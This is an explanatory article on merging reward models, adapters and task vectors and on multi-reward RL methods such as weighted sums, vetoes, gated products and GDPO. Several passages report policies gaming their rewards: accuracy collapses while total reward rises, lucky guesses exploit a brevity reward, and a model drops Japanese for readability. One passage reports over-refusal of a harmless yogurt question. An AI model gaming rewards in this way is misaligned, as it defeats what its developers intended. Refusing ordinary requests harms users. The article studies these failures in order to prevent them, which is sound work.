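# Combining separately trained reward models, adapters and task vectors without interference

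## Reward models, adapters and task vectors, and what interference means

Developers often teach a language model different things in separate training runs and combine the results afterwards. For example, one run teaches it to write code and another teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The developer then adds reward scores, multiplies output probabilities, or sums the changes that training made to the weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine what a model does). Each separately trained part is a component. The checkpoint all components start from is the base model, and a full model fine-tuned from it for one purpose is a specialist. Interference is a loss in the combined model that none of the components has on its own.

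Suppose a developer has one specialist that refuses harmful requests and another that writes code, both trained from the same base model, and wants a single model that does both. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with 7-billion-parameter models. The base model averaged 11.8 out of 100 on code benchmarks and 51.3 on safety benchmarks. The code specialist scored 50.4 on code and 75.3 on safety, while the safety specialist scored 15.7 on code and 94.6 on safety. Averaging the weights of four specialists, for code, safety, mathematics and tool use, produced a model that scored 25.1 on code and 78.5 on safety. A single model of the same size trained on all four domains together scored 43.6 and 92.8. In this comparison, both the averaged specialists and the joint model skipped mid-training, a stage of continued pretraining on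 large domain corpora. Since one model of that size can learn both skills, the averaging probably caused most of the shortfall.

Training everything together is often impractical. Sometimes no one is allowed to pool the data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model for that situation. Each data owner trains a part of the model on a closed dataset, and users can later leave out that part, along with its data, without retraining. In other cases the obstacle is organisational. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, explains that teams work on different capabilities at their own pace, each choosing its own training settings and amount of data. According to the report, merging combines their work and leaves room to rebalance the capabilities. It gives code and safety as an example of capabilities with very different data.

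Separate training also takes less compute when a developer adds domains one at a time. With joint training, adding a tenth domain means training on all ten again, so reaching ten domains takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 domain-sized training jobs. Training each domain separately takes ten. Morrison and colleagues therefore describe retraining as quadratic in the number of domains and separate training as linear. Some ways of combining components also let the developer adjust the trade-off after training, for example by changing the refusal component's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 without retraining.

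Large developers now routinely combine separately trained models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Kimi K3 combines nine specialists and that Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combine more than ten. Their developers do this by distillation (training one student model under the specialists' guidance) rather than by arithmetic on weights.

### What the components are

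Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. The base model can be a raw text predictor or, as in Morrison and colleagues' work, a model that already follows instructions and holds conversations.

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output a number instead of text. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled with which one people preferred, and learns to score the preferred response higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train another language model, called the policy, which is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

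Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. The usual safeguard is a penalty on drifting from a reference policy π₀, normally the model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x and a response y, training looks for the policy π that maximises

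average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This problem has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and the reward model scores them one point apart, the trained policy prefers the better one by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and by a factor of 55 at β = 0.25. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the units of a reward model matter even when its rankings do not change. The formula does not cover every modern training run: *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale runs with no explicit KL penalty at all.

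An adapter is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA

When W₀ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank (the inner dimension of the product) is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. For the merging experiments in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) trained rank-16 adapters of this kind on 3,000 examples per task.

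A task vector records everything that fine-tuning changed. It is the specialist's weights minus the base model's:

τ = θ − θ₀

For a matrix with an adapter, the product BA is that matrix's part of the task vector, so a developer can combine adapters and fully fine-tuned specialists in the same sum. The developer has to add the products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the factors first and then multiplying, (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), introduces two extra terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither adapter learned.

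### Three places to combine them

The earliest opportunity comes before the policy has trained at all. The developer takes a reward model for helpfulness and one for safety and adds their scores:

R(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y)

Developers then train one policy on R. The two reward models may have different architectures, since only their scores are added. The method needs a set of prompts and a full reinforcement learning run, and changing w₁ or w₂ requires another run. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that the sum is sensitive to the scale of each reward and that developers have to retune the weights for every task.

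Their alternative works on finished policies, at the moment of generation. In its simplest form it multiplies two output distributions, each raised to a power, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)ᵃ · π₂(y|x)¹⁻ᵃ

In practice, the mixture takes a weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, for each token (a word or piece of one). Suppose the code specialist complies with a harmful coding request with probability 0.9 and the refusal specialist with probability 0.01. At a = 0.5, the mixture complies with probability 0.23, whereas averaging the probabilities would give about 0.46. Multiplication therefore lets a confident component nearly rule out a response.

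Mixing outputs needs no training data beyond what the components have already used, and *a* can change from one request to the next. However, every component has to run for every token. Liang and colleagues build all their policies from one shared network with a short learned prefix for each, and running them as a single batch keeps the delay per token to that of one pass. Memory and arithmetic still grow in proportion to the number of policies. The components must also share a vocabulary so that their logits refer to the same tokens.

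Adding scores and multiplying policies give the same result if π₁ and π₂ are the exact RLHF solutions for R₁ and R₂, with the same π₀ and β. Substituting the solution above into the product gives π₀ · exp((aR₁ + (1−a)R₂)/β), up to rescaling, which is the policy that exact training on the weighted sum of scores would produce. Real training only approximates these solutions, so the two methods differ in practice.

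The last place is the weights themselves:

θ = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂)

Here α is the merge coefficient. For two specialists, α = 0.5 gives their average and α = 1 gives their plain sum (*Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). Conventions vary, so a coefficient means little without its formula. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) rescales the task vectors to equal length, averages them, and multiplies the average by a coefficient that defaults to 0.5 for two specialists, so the default merge applies a quarter of the sum of the rescaled vectors.

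Merging by a fixed formula needs no data or training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one specialist, but the method has the strictest requirements. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists a shared pretrained starting point and identical architectures among them. Developers also still need to evaluate the merged model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) tested four models on two combinations of tasks and found that the performance of merged weights varied with model size and with the tasks involved.

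### Four failures with one name

People use "interference" for at least four different things, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

A value conflict exists before any models are combined. Suppose someone asks for working malware. Code that does the job scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a refusal scores 0 and 1. With equal weights the two responses tie, and with weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety the malware scores higher. No response satisfies both rewards, whatever the method of combination, so someone has to decide which value takes priority on such requests. Milder conflicts are far more common. Liang and colleagues point out that in general no single policy maximises every reward at once, but a response can fall short of the maximum on both and still be good enough on both.

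One component can also overwhelm another simply because it is larger. Suppose helpfulness scores run from −10 to 10 and safety scores from 0 to 1. A reckless response that scores 6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety totals 6.1, beating a careful one that scores 5 and 0.9 and totals 5.9. Dividing the helpfulness scores by ten makes the careful response win by 1.4 to 0.7. Rescaling is enough here because the problem was the difference in scale, not a conflict between helpfulness and safety. Weight changes can differ in size too. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged a refusal specialist with a harm-recognition specialist whose weight changes were four to five times smaller, and the ability to recognize harm was almost entirely lost.

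The effects of merged components don't simply add, because each layer of a network acts on the output of earlier layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again. One component raises the first factor to 2, and another raises the second factor to 2. For an input of 1, either change alone moves the output from 1 to 2. Adding the two effects predicts 3, but the merged network gives 2 × 2 = 4. A language model has dozens of layers, and changes in different layers multiply in the same way.

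To measure this, Zhu and colleagues run four models on the same prompt: the base model, each component alone, and the merge. The additive prediction is the first component's logits plus the second's minus the base model's, and the interaction is the distance between that prediction and the merge's actual logits. They report the interaction as a percentage of the merge's distance from the base model. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, this percentage was about six percentage points higher on code prompts for a code-and-safety merge than for a code-and-mathematics merge. There was no difference on mathematics prompts. An interaction is not always harmful, since the merge may differ from the prediction in a useful way. When it is harmful, smaller changes help. In the toy network, raising each factor to 1.5 instead of 2 reduces the excess from 1 to 0.25. Mixing at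 the outputs avoids the problem entirely, because the developer then runs the additive prediction itself.

Merge collapse, the most drastic of the four, occurs when the merged model performs far worse than the base model. Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist and a code specialist built on Qwen2.5-7B. Over six general benchmarks, the base model averaged 68.0, the specialists 61.5 and 64.8, and the merged model 49.5. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the base model solved 62.8 percent and the merged model solved none. With a different prompt format, the merged model solved 13.4 percent, which is still poor for a merge that includes a code specialist. Morrison and colleagues also saw collapse when they averaged specialists that had been through mid-training. Their merged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the base model, and scored 0.4 on code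 and 9.1 on safety.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measure a merged model's loss against the specialists. If a base model scores 40 on a task, its specialist 80 and the merged model 50, their formula gives a loss of 37.5 percent, even though the merged model scores ten points higher than the base model.

The evidence so far suggests that collapse is not just severe non-additivity. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) computed the non-additive part of collapsed merges' internal activations and erased it while the models ran. The scores did not recover for either of the two kinds of collapse or either of the two model sizes tested. Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the components' separate changes to the weights, so the remedy is to shrink those changes or not to merge. Shrinking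 has a limit, however. When Lee and colleagues cut their averaged change to 2.2 percent of its length, the score returned to 68.1, but the result was very nearly the base model again.

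## Deciding whether the values can be added at all

Adding two reward scores ranks every possible response on one scale. Depending on the values involved, that ranking may not match the developer's own, and more accurate reward models don't guarantee that it will. The same problem applies to multiplying policies, because multiplying exactly trained policies amounts to training on a weighted sum of their rewards.

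### What a weighted sum assumes

In the sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, a gain of one point in R₁ always offsets a loss of w₁/w₂ points in R₂. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, one more point of helpfulness offsets a loss of 1.5 points of safety. This rate is the same whether the question is about cooking or explosives, and however unsafe the response already is.

Multi-attribute utility theory, the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, gives the conditions under which a sum can represent someone's preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, for continuous preferences over three or more attributes that each matter, a sum works if and only if the trade-offs between some attributes never depend on the levels of the others. Two attributes need a somewhat stronger condition. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple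 Objectives* explains how to test for this. The analyst fixes some attributes at a poor level and asks which of two options the person prefers when they differ only in the remaining attributes, then fixes the same attributes at a good level and asks again. If the answer changes, a sum cannot represent the person's preferences.

Scores for correctness and detail can't simply be added if the value of detail depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a developer prefers a detailed answer to a brief one when the answer is correct, but a brief one when it is wrong, because a long wrong answer wastes more time and sounds more convincing. Let a sum award C points for a correct answer, W for a wrong one, D for a detailed one and B for a brief one. The first preference requires C + D > C + B, so D must exceed B. The second requires W + B > W + D, so B must exceed D. No numbers satisfy both,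 even if the two scores are reweighted or rescaled. The developer needs a rule that rewards detail only when the answer is correct.

Adding the values requires a further condition in reinforcement learning, because training maximises an average over many random responses. Imagine two models that are each correct half the time and detailed half the time. One is detailed only when it is correct, and the other only when it is wrong. Every weighted sum of correctness and detail gives them the same average score. A sum is therefore suitable only if the developer cares how often each value is satisfied, and not whether both are satisfied in the same response.

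### One value can buy off another

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to care for simulated dementia patients. One score, from 0 to 8, rated progress on a task such as getting the patient to take medication. A separate yes-or-no judgement recorded safety violations, such as agreeing that the patient should take a second dose. They point out that if the safety judgement is simply added to the progress score, a conversation that scores 8 for progress but contains a violation can outrank a safe one that scores 5.

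Raising the penalty for violations may not be enough to make safe conversations score higher. Two of the comparison methods subtracted 5 points for a violation. On the task score alone, a safe conversation that scores 5 then beats a violating one that scores 8, by 5 to 3. But conversations also earned up to 8 points for respectful care and up to 4 for the patient's final state. If the violating conversation earns 8 and 4 on these and the safe one earns 5 and 2, the violating one wins by 15 to 12. To rule this out, the penalty has to exceed 20 points, the combined range of the three scores, and it has to be larger still once the rewards for individual turns are included.

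Song and colleagues treat safety as a veto instead of adding it to the other rewards. In their method, a violation replaces the conversation's entire reward with a fixed penalty lower than any safe conversation can receive. Adding only this veto to an existing training method cut violations from 7.6 to 2.8 percent of test conversations, while the quality of care fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they added it to a version with better feedback on individual turns, violations fell from 6.8 to 2.1 percent and quality stayed at 0.82. The veto seems to reduce quality little, if at all, but it covers only what the safety judge detects, and training with it did not eliminate violations.

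An easy value can also outweigh a hard one in the sum without any dramatic violation. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a choice between two ways of answering, where an answer scores one point for being correct and one for being brief. Suppose a quick guess is always brief and is right 10 percent of the time, so it scores 1.1 points on average. A worked solution that is right 91 percent of the time and brief 10 percent of the time averages 1.01, less than the guess, even though it is far more likely to be right.

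They prove that, in this simplified setting, training leads the policy to the guess, regardless of which answer it favoured at first. The proof covers GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The proof applies to any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone.

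In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of reward hacking while training a mathematics model with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length control. Under this weighting, a correct answer in the wrong format earns as much as a wrong answer in the right format. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

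By the end, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 55.9 to 37.5 percent, even though the average of its three scores had risen from 46.0 to 75.4. The same equal weights raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5 to 15.9 percent. A sum with this flaw can still be useful, particularly when the starting model has a lot to learn, but a higher total doesn't show that the hardest value improved.

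### Constraints, minimums, products and priorities

Li and colleagues also compared several ways to combine correctness with a second reward on mathematics problems. In one setting, the second reward was for responses under 200 tokens. In the other, it was for negative final answers, a deliberately flawed reward because only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each trained model solved in at least one of four attempts.

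| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answer, 1.7B model | Negative answer, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Learned constraint | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gated product | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

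A small weight on the second reward worked in only one of the four cases, partly because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. For example, if brevity has a weight of 0.1, and all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong but four are brief, the brief ones get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After the division, the brief responses are reinforced as strongly as they would be with a weight of 1.

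The gated product did best. It gives a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. The example about detail needed this same rule. On the 4B model, the gated product shortened responses by 44 percent but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

The method's main drawback is that someone has to decide which value comes first. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and putting first the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, on the theory that large movements are a sign of shortcuts. This test picked correctness every time, but they acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee a good reward and that the method does not handle several primary values. The method is therefore of little use to a developer who considers helpfulness and safety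 equally important.

Combining scores with an ordinary product doesn't require ranking the values, but it does require a meaningful zero. Suppose two responses score (1, 5) and (2, 3). Their products are 5 and 6, so the second wins. If we add 2 to every score from the first reward model, the products become 15 and 12, and the first wins. A reward model trained on pairs of responses learns only the differences between scores, so this shift doesn't change anything it learned. Negative scores are a worse problem, because two very negative scores multiply to a large positive product.

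Taking the minimum protects the value with the lowest score but ignores the rest, so (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) tie. It also depends on the two scores sharing a scale. When both scores are 0 or 1, as in the experiment above, the minimum is 1 only when both scores are 1. A correct long solution therefore got the same zero reward as a wrong one, and the untrained models wrote a short correct answer less than 1 percent of the time. Lucky guesses with no working were probably the easiest way to get any reward.

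A constraint replaces the exchange rate with a floor. The developer chooses one reward R₀ to maximise and sets a minimum b for each of the others, a formulation that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out for RLHF:

maximise the average of R₀ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to the average of Rⱼ ≥ bⱼ for every other reward j

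The algorithm still trains on a weighted sum, but it learns the weights as it goes. The weight on Rⱼ rises while Rⱼ's average is below the floor and falls, possibly to zero, while the average is above it. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used learned weights of this kind, and the "learned constraint" in the table is adapted from its method. The poor results in the table come from artificial rewards, so they are stronger evidence of a problem with easy second rewards than of one with constraints. A more general weakness is that the floor applies to an average. A policy whose responses all score 0.95 for safety meets a floor of 0.95, but so does a policy that scores 1 on nineteen of every twenty responses and 0 on the other.

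With strict priority, the developer compares responses on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Debreu showed in 1954 that no single numerical score can represent such an ordering when both attributes vary continuously, which is a problem for algorithms that need one number per response. Strict priority also gives absurd results with fine-grained scores, since a useless response with a safety score of 0.801 beats an excellent one with 0.800. It becomes workable when the first value is a yes-or-no judgement, as in Song and colleagues' veto. A veto therefore looks like the best of these options for failures that are unacceptable even once, with a weighted sum or a constraint for the remaining values.

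### Responses that no weights select

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and their scores for helpfulness and safety are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third response never has the highest sum. It does rank first if the two scores are combined by taking their minimum or their product.

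The penalty for drifting from the reference policy does not change this. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, training on the sum at equal weights makes the third response, the compromise, less likely. The exact RLHF solution lowers its probability from 33 percent to 31 percent at β = 1 and to 16 percent at β = 0.1.

Defenders of weighted sums can reasonably reply that a policy that picks the first and second responses half the time each averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both values. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state the general result that weighted sums can reach every efficient trade-off if the available policies include all mixtures of one another. They call this an idealisation for any single model.

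Yet every response from the mixture still fails one value completely. Someone who asks a medical question gets either dangerous advice or a refusal, and a good average over other people's conversations doesn't help them. A mixture is fine if a chatbot should be funny sometimes and concise sometimes. But safety usually has to hold in each response, so a developer should score responses individually and not rely on averages.

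### Counting disagreements before training

Before paying for a training run, a developer can estimate how much two values conflict. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the starting model, scores them with both reward models, and counts how often both models rank a pair of responses in the same order. Two unrelated rewards would agree on about 50 percent of pairs. Both responses in a pair should answer the same prompt, because a policy never has to choose between responses to different prompts.

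Lee, Cho and Park measured this agreement on responses from a model that had not yet been trained on either reward. They also reported the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Dataset | Rewards | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) | Harmless and helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails (harmful prompts) | Harmless and helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
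| BeaverTails | Humorous and helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humorous and helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | Good summary and faithful | 43.6% | −0.191 |

On both assistant datasets, the harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed on the order of about three pairs in four. On summaries, the summary and faithfulness rewards agreed about as often as chance would predict, so they were nearly unrelated and left little to trade off. When Lee, Cho and Park replaced the summary reward with another that agreed with faithfulness about as often (43.8 percent), their method gave nearly identical responses at every setting of the weights. Even separate training runs for each setting produced only slightly different results.

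Low agreement does not prove that no response can satisfy both values. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The two reward models disagree on every pair, so agreement is 0 percent, but the third response is nearly perfect on both and has the highest combined score at equal weights. If the third response scored (0.4, 0.4) instead, agreement would still be 0 percent, but no weights would select it. A developer should therefore also count the prompts for which at least one sampled response scores acceptably on both. Even a count of zero describes only the responses the starting model already writes, and training can change those. After training by Lee, Cho and Park, a model asked which animals one can hunt for fun listed several at equal weights and added advice about laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

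Disagreement can also come from a faulty reward model. On HH-RLHF, Lee, Cho and Park found that policies trained mostly for harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training rewarded the refusal, and another harmlessness model penalised it. Some of the conflict measured on HH-RLHF therefore probably comes from scoring errors. Such errors are a less likely explanation for BeaverTails, where agreement was just as low but the prompts are harmful and refusing is appropriate. Someone has to read a sample of the disagreements to tell scoring errors from real conflict.

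High agreement between two reward models can also be misleading. If 95 percent of prompts are harmless and the models agree on all of them, overall agreement will be at least 95 percent even if they disagree on every dangerous prompt. Measuring agreement separately on ordinary, borderline and dangerous prompts would reveal this. The models can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

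### When the scores stop tracking quality

All of this assumes the scores are accurate. As training raises an imperfect reward model's score, real quality usually rises for a while and may then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this in single reward models, with a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones but overoptimized by about as much.

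A reward can correlate well with quality and still fail in this way. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that policies exploited proxy rewards in simulated environments, and the proxy and true reward were positively correlated in three of the four environments.

With several reward models, the safe stopping points can move. Suppose that two reward models give scores a and b, and that real quality is

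Q = 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab

where the last term stands for a fault the two share, such as a liking for padding. If the developer raises only a and leaves b at 0, quality peaks at a = 1, and by symmetry the same holds for b. If both rise together, quality peaks at a = b = 2/3, where Q is 1.33. Pushing both to 1, the point that looked safe for each alone, brings Q back down to 1.

Moskovitz and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on each reward alone, an independent measure of quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and it peaked at a different pair of scores from those where quality had peaked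 with each reward alone.

This evidence is suggestive but thin, because the peak was estimated from a fitted surface rather than observed in any model they trained, and quality was measured by averaging automatic text metrics, without human ratings. Their remedy was to use the estimated peaks as targets or limits in constrained training, so that each score rises only as far as it remains informative.

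Later work supports the worry but does not show that a decline is inevitable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of errors in a reward model grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting, β, weakens. Shared errors add up in a plain sum, so if two reward models each overrate the same response by one point, the exact RLHF solution inflates its odds by a factor of 7.4 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting by its score does no damage. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the responses that training makes more common.

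A developer cannot learn this from the starting model alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform alike on their training data can score the same responses very differently once the policy moves away from that data. The developer therefore needs to repeat the agreement count on fresh responses during training, alongside human ratings or another quality measure that the policy is not trained on.

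## Putting separately trained reward models on one scale

Rank agreement depends only on how two reward models order responses, but the sum of their scores also depends on how far apart those scores are. Each model can order every pair correctly and the sum can still be misleading. The comparisons used to train the models don't determine the overall level of the scores, and the spread of the scores depends on how often raters agreed.

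### What pairwise comparisons determine

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every score therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. So a poem that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than a piece of legal advice that scores 2. More generally, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, scores are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect.

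Reward models can be combined in a weighted sum without fixing a zero point for each one. In the exact RLHF solution, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt multiplies their unnormalized probabilities by the same factor, and dividing by the normalizer Z(x) removes that factor. Minimums, products and constraint floors do depend on the zero point, so a developer who uses one of them has to fix it first.

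The data do determine the size of the differences. If a share p of raters prefers the first response, the best-fitting gap is

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that on a typical pair, 90 percent of raters agree about which response is more helpful, but only 60 percent agree about which is safer. The reward gaps are then ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for helpfulness and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for safety. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, each by the typical margin, the more helpful one scores 1.79 higher in an equally weighted sum. Equal weights therefore favor helpfulness, and safety would need 5.4 times as much weight to produce a tie.

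Careless labelling alone can produce such a difference. If attentive raters would also agree 90 percent of the time about safety, but three quarters of the safety labels came from people clicking at random, agreement would fall to 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60 percent. The gap would then shrink from 2.20 to 0.41, even though the responses and the importance of safety were the same. If every rater agrees, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the gap the model actually learns depends on details such as when training stops.

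Raters may also split 60 to 40 because the two responses really are almost equally safe, in which case a small gap is appropriate and the developer shouldn't stretch the smaller scores. The developer can't tell from agreement rates which explanation is correct. One way to determine how much each score should count is to ask some raters which response they prefer overall, and then fit w₁ and w₂ so that σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂) predicts their choices, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two responses on each score. This takes far less data than training a reward model because there are only two numbers to fit.

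### How GRPO rescales a sum

GRPO, the algorithm behind several of the experiments above, already rescales rewards as part of its normal operation. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a second model to predict how well a response should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The reward functions score each response, and the developer adds the scores into a total r.
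3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each response an advantage, A = (r − mean) / SD.
4. The update makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much each update gains from changing a token's probability.

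For totals of 5, 3, 3 and 1, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 100 to every total, or multiplying every total by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore removes the arbitrary level and unit of a single reward model. When the total is a sum of several models' rewards, GRPO normalizes only that sum, so any imbalance between the parts remains.

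Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of this imbalance in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards whose standard deviations differ by the factor of 5.4 above, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.18, so the reward with the smaller standard deviation has little effect on training.

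Ichihara and colleagues also showed this in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues normalised the rewards separately before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8 percent.

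Summing rewards before normalizing them also loses information when their scales are equal. Suppose two rewards are each 0 or 1, and a group has two responses. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the totals are 0 and 2, both are 1. The advantages are −1 and +1 in either case, so a response that satisfies both rewards gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference.

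### Normalising each reward first

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. It computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds these advantages:

A = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/SD₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/SD₂

A reward contributes zero when all the responses tie on it. In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2. Ichihara and colleagues had used the same formula with equal weights. GDPO adds a last step that rescales the summed advantages across the whole training batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

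The method can also separate responses with equal totals. Suppose there are four responses. The first is correct but badly formatted, the next two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is neither correct nor well formatted. Plain GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct response 0.73 and the well-formatted ones 0.42, because correctness was rarer in the group.

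GDPO still loses some distinctions between responses. In a group of three where the first two responses satisfy only one reward and the third satisfies only the other, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so at equal weights they cancel to zero. Liu and colleagues cite this same group but suggest that GDPO keeps a signal there.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of task. For tool calling, where a model must issue correctly structured commands to other software, they used one reward for format and another for correctness. They averaged the tool-calling results over five runs. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages, and the mathematics results are from AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

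| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool calling | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool calling | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
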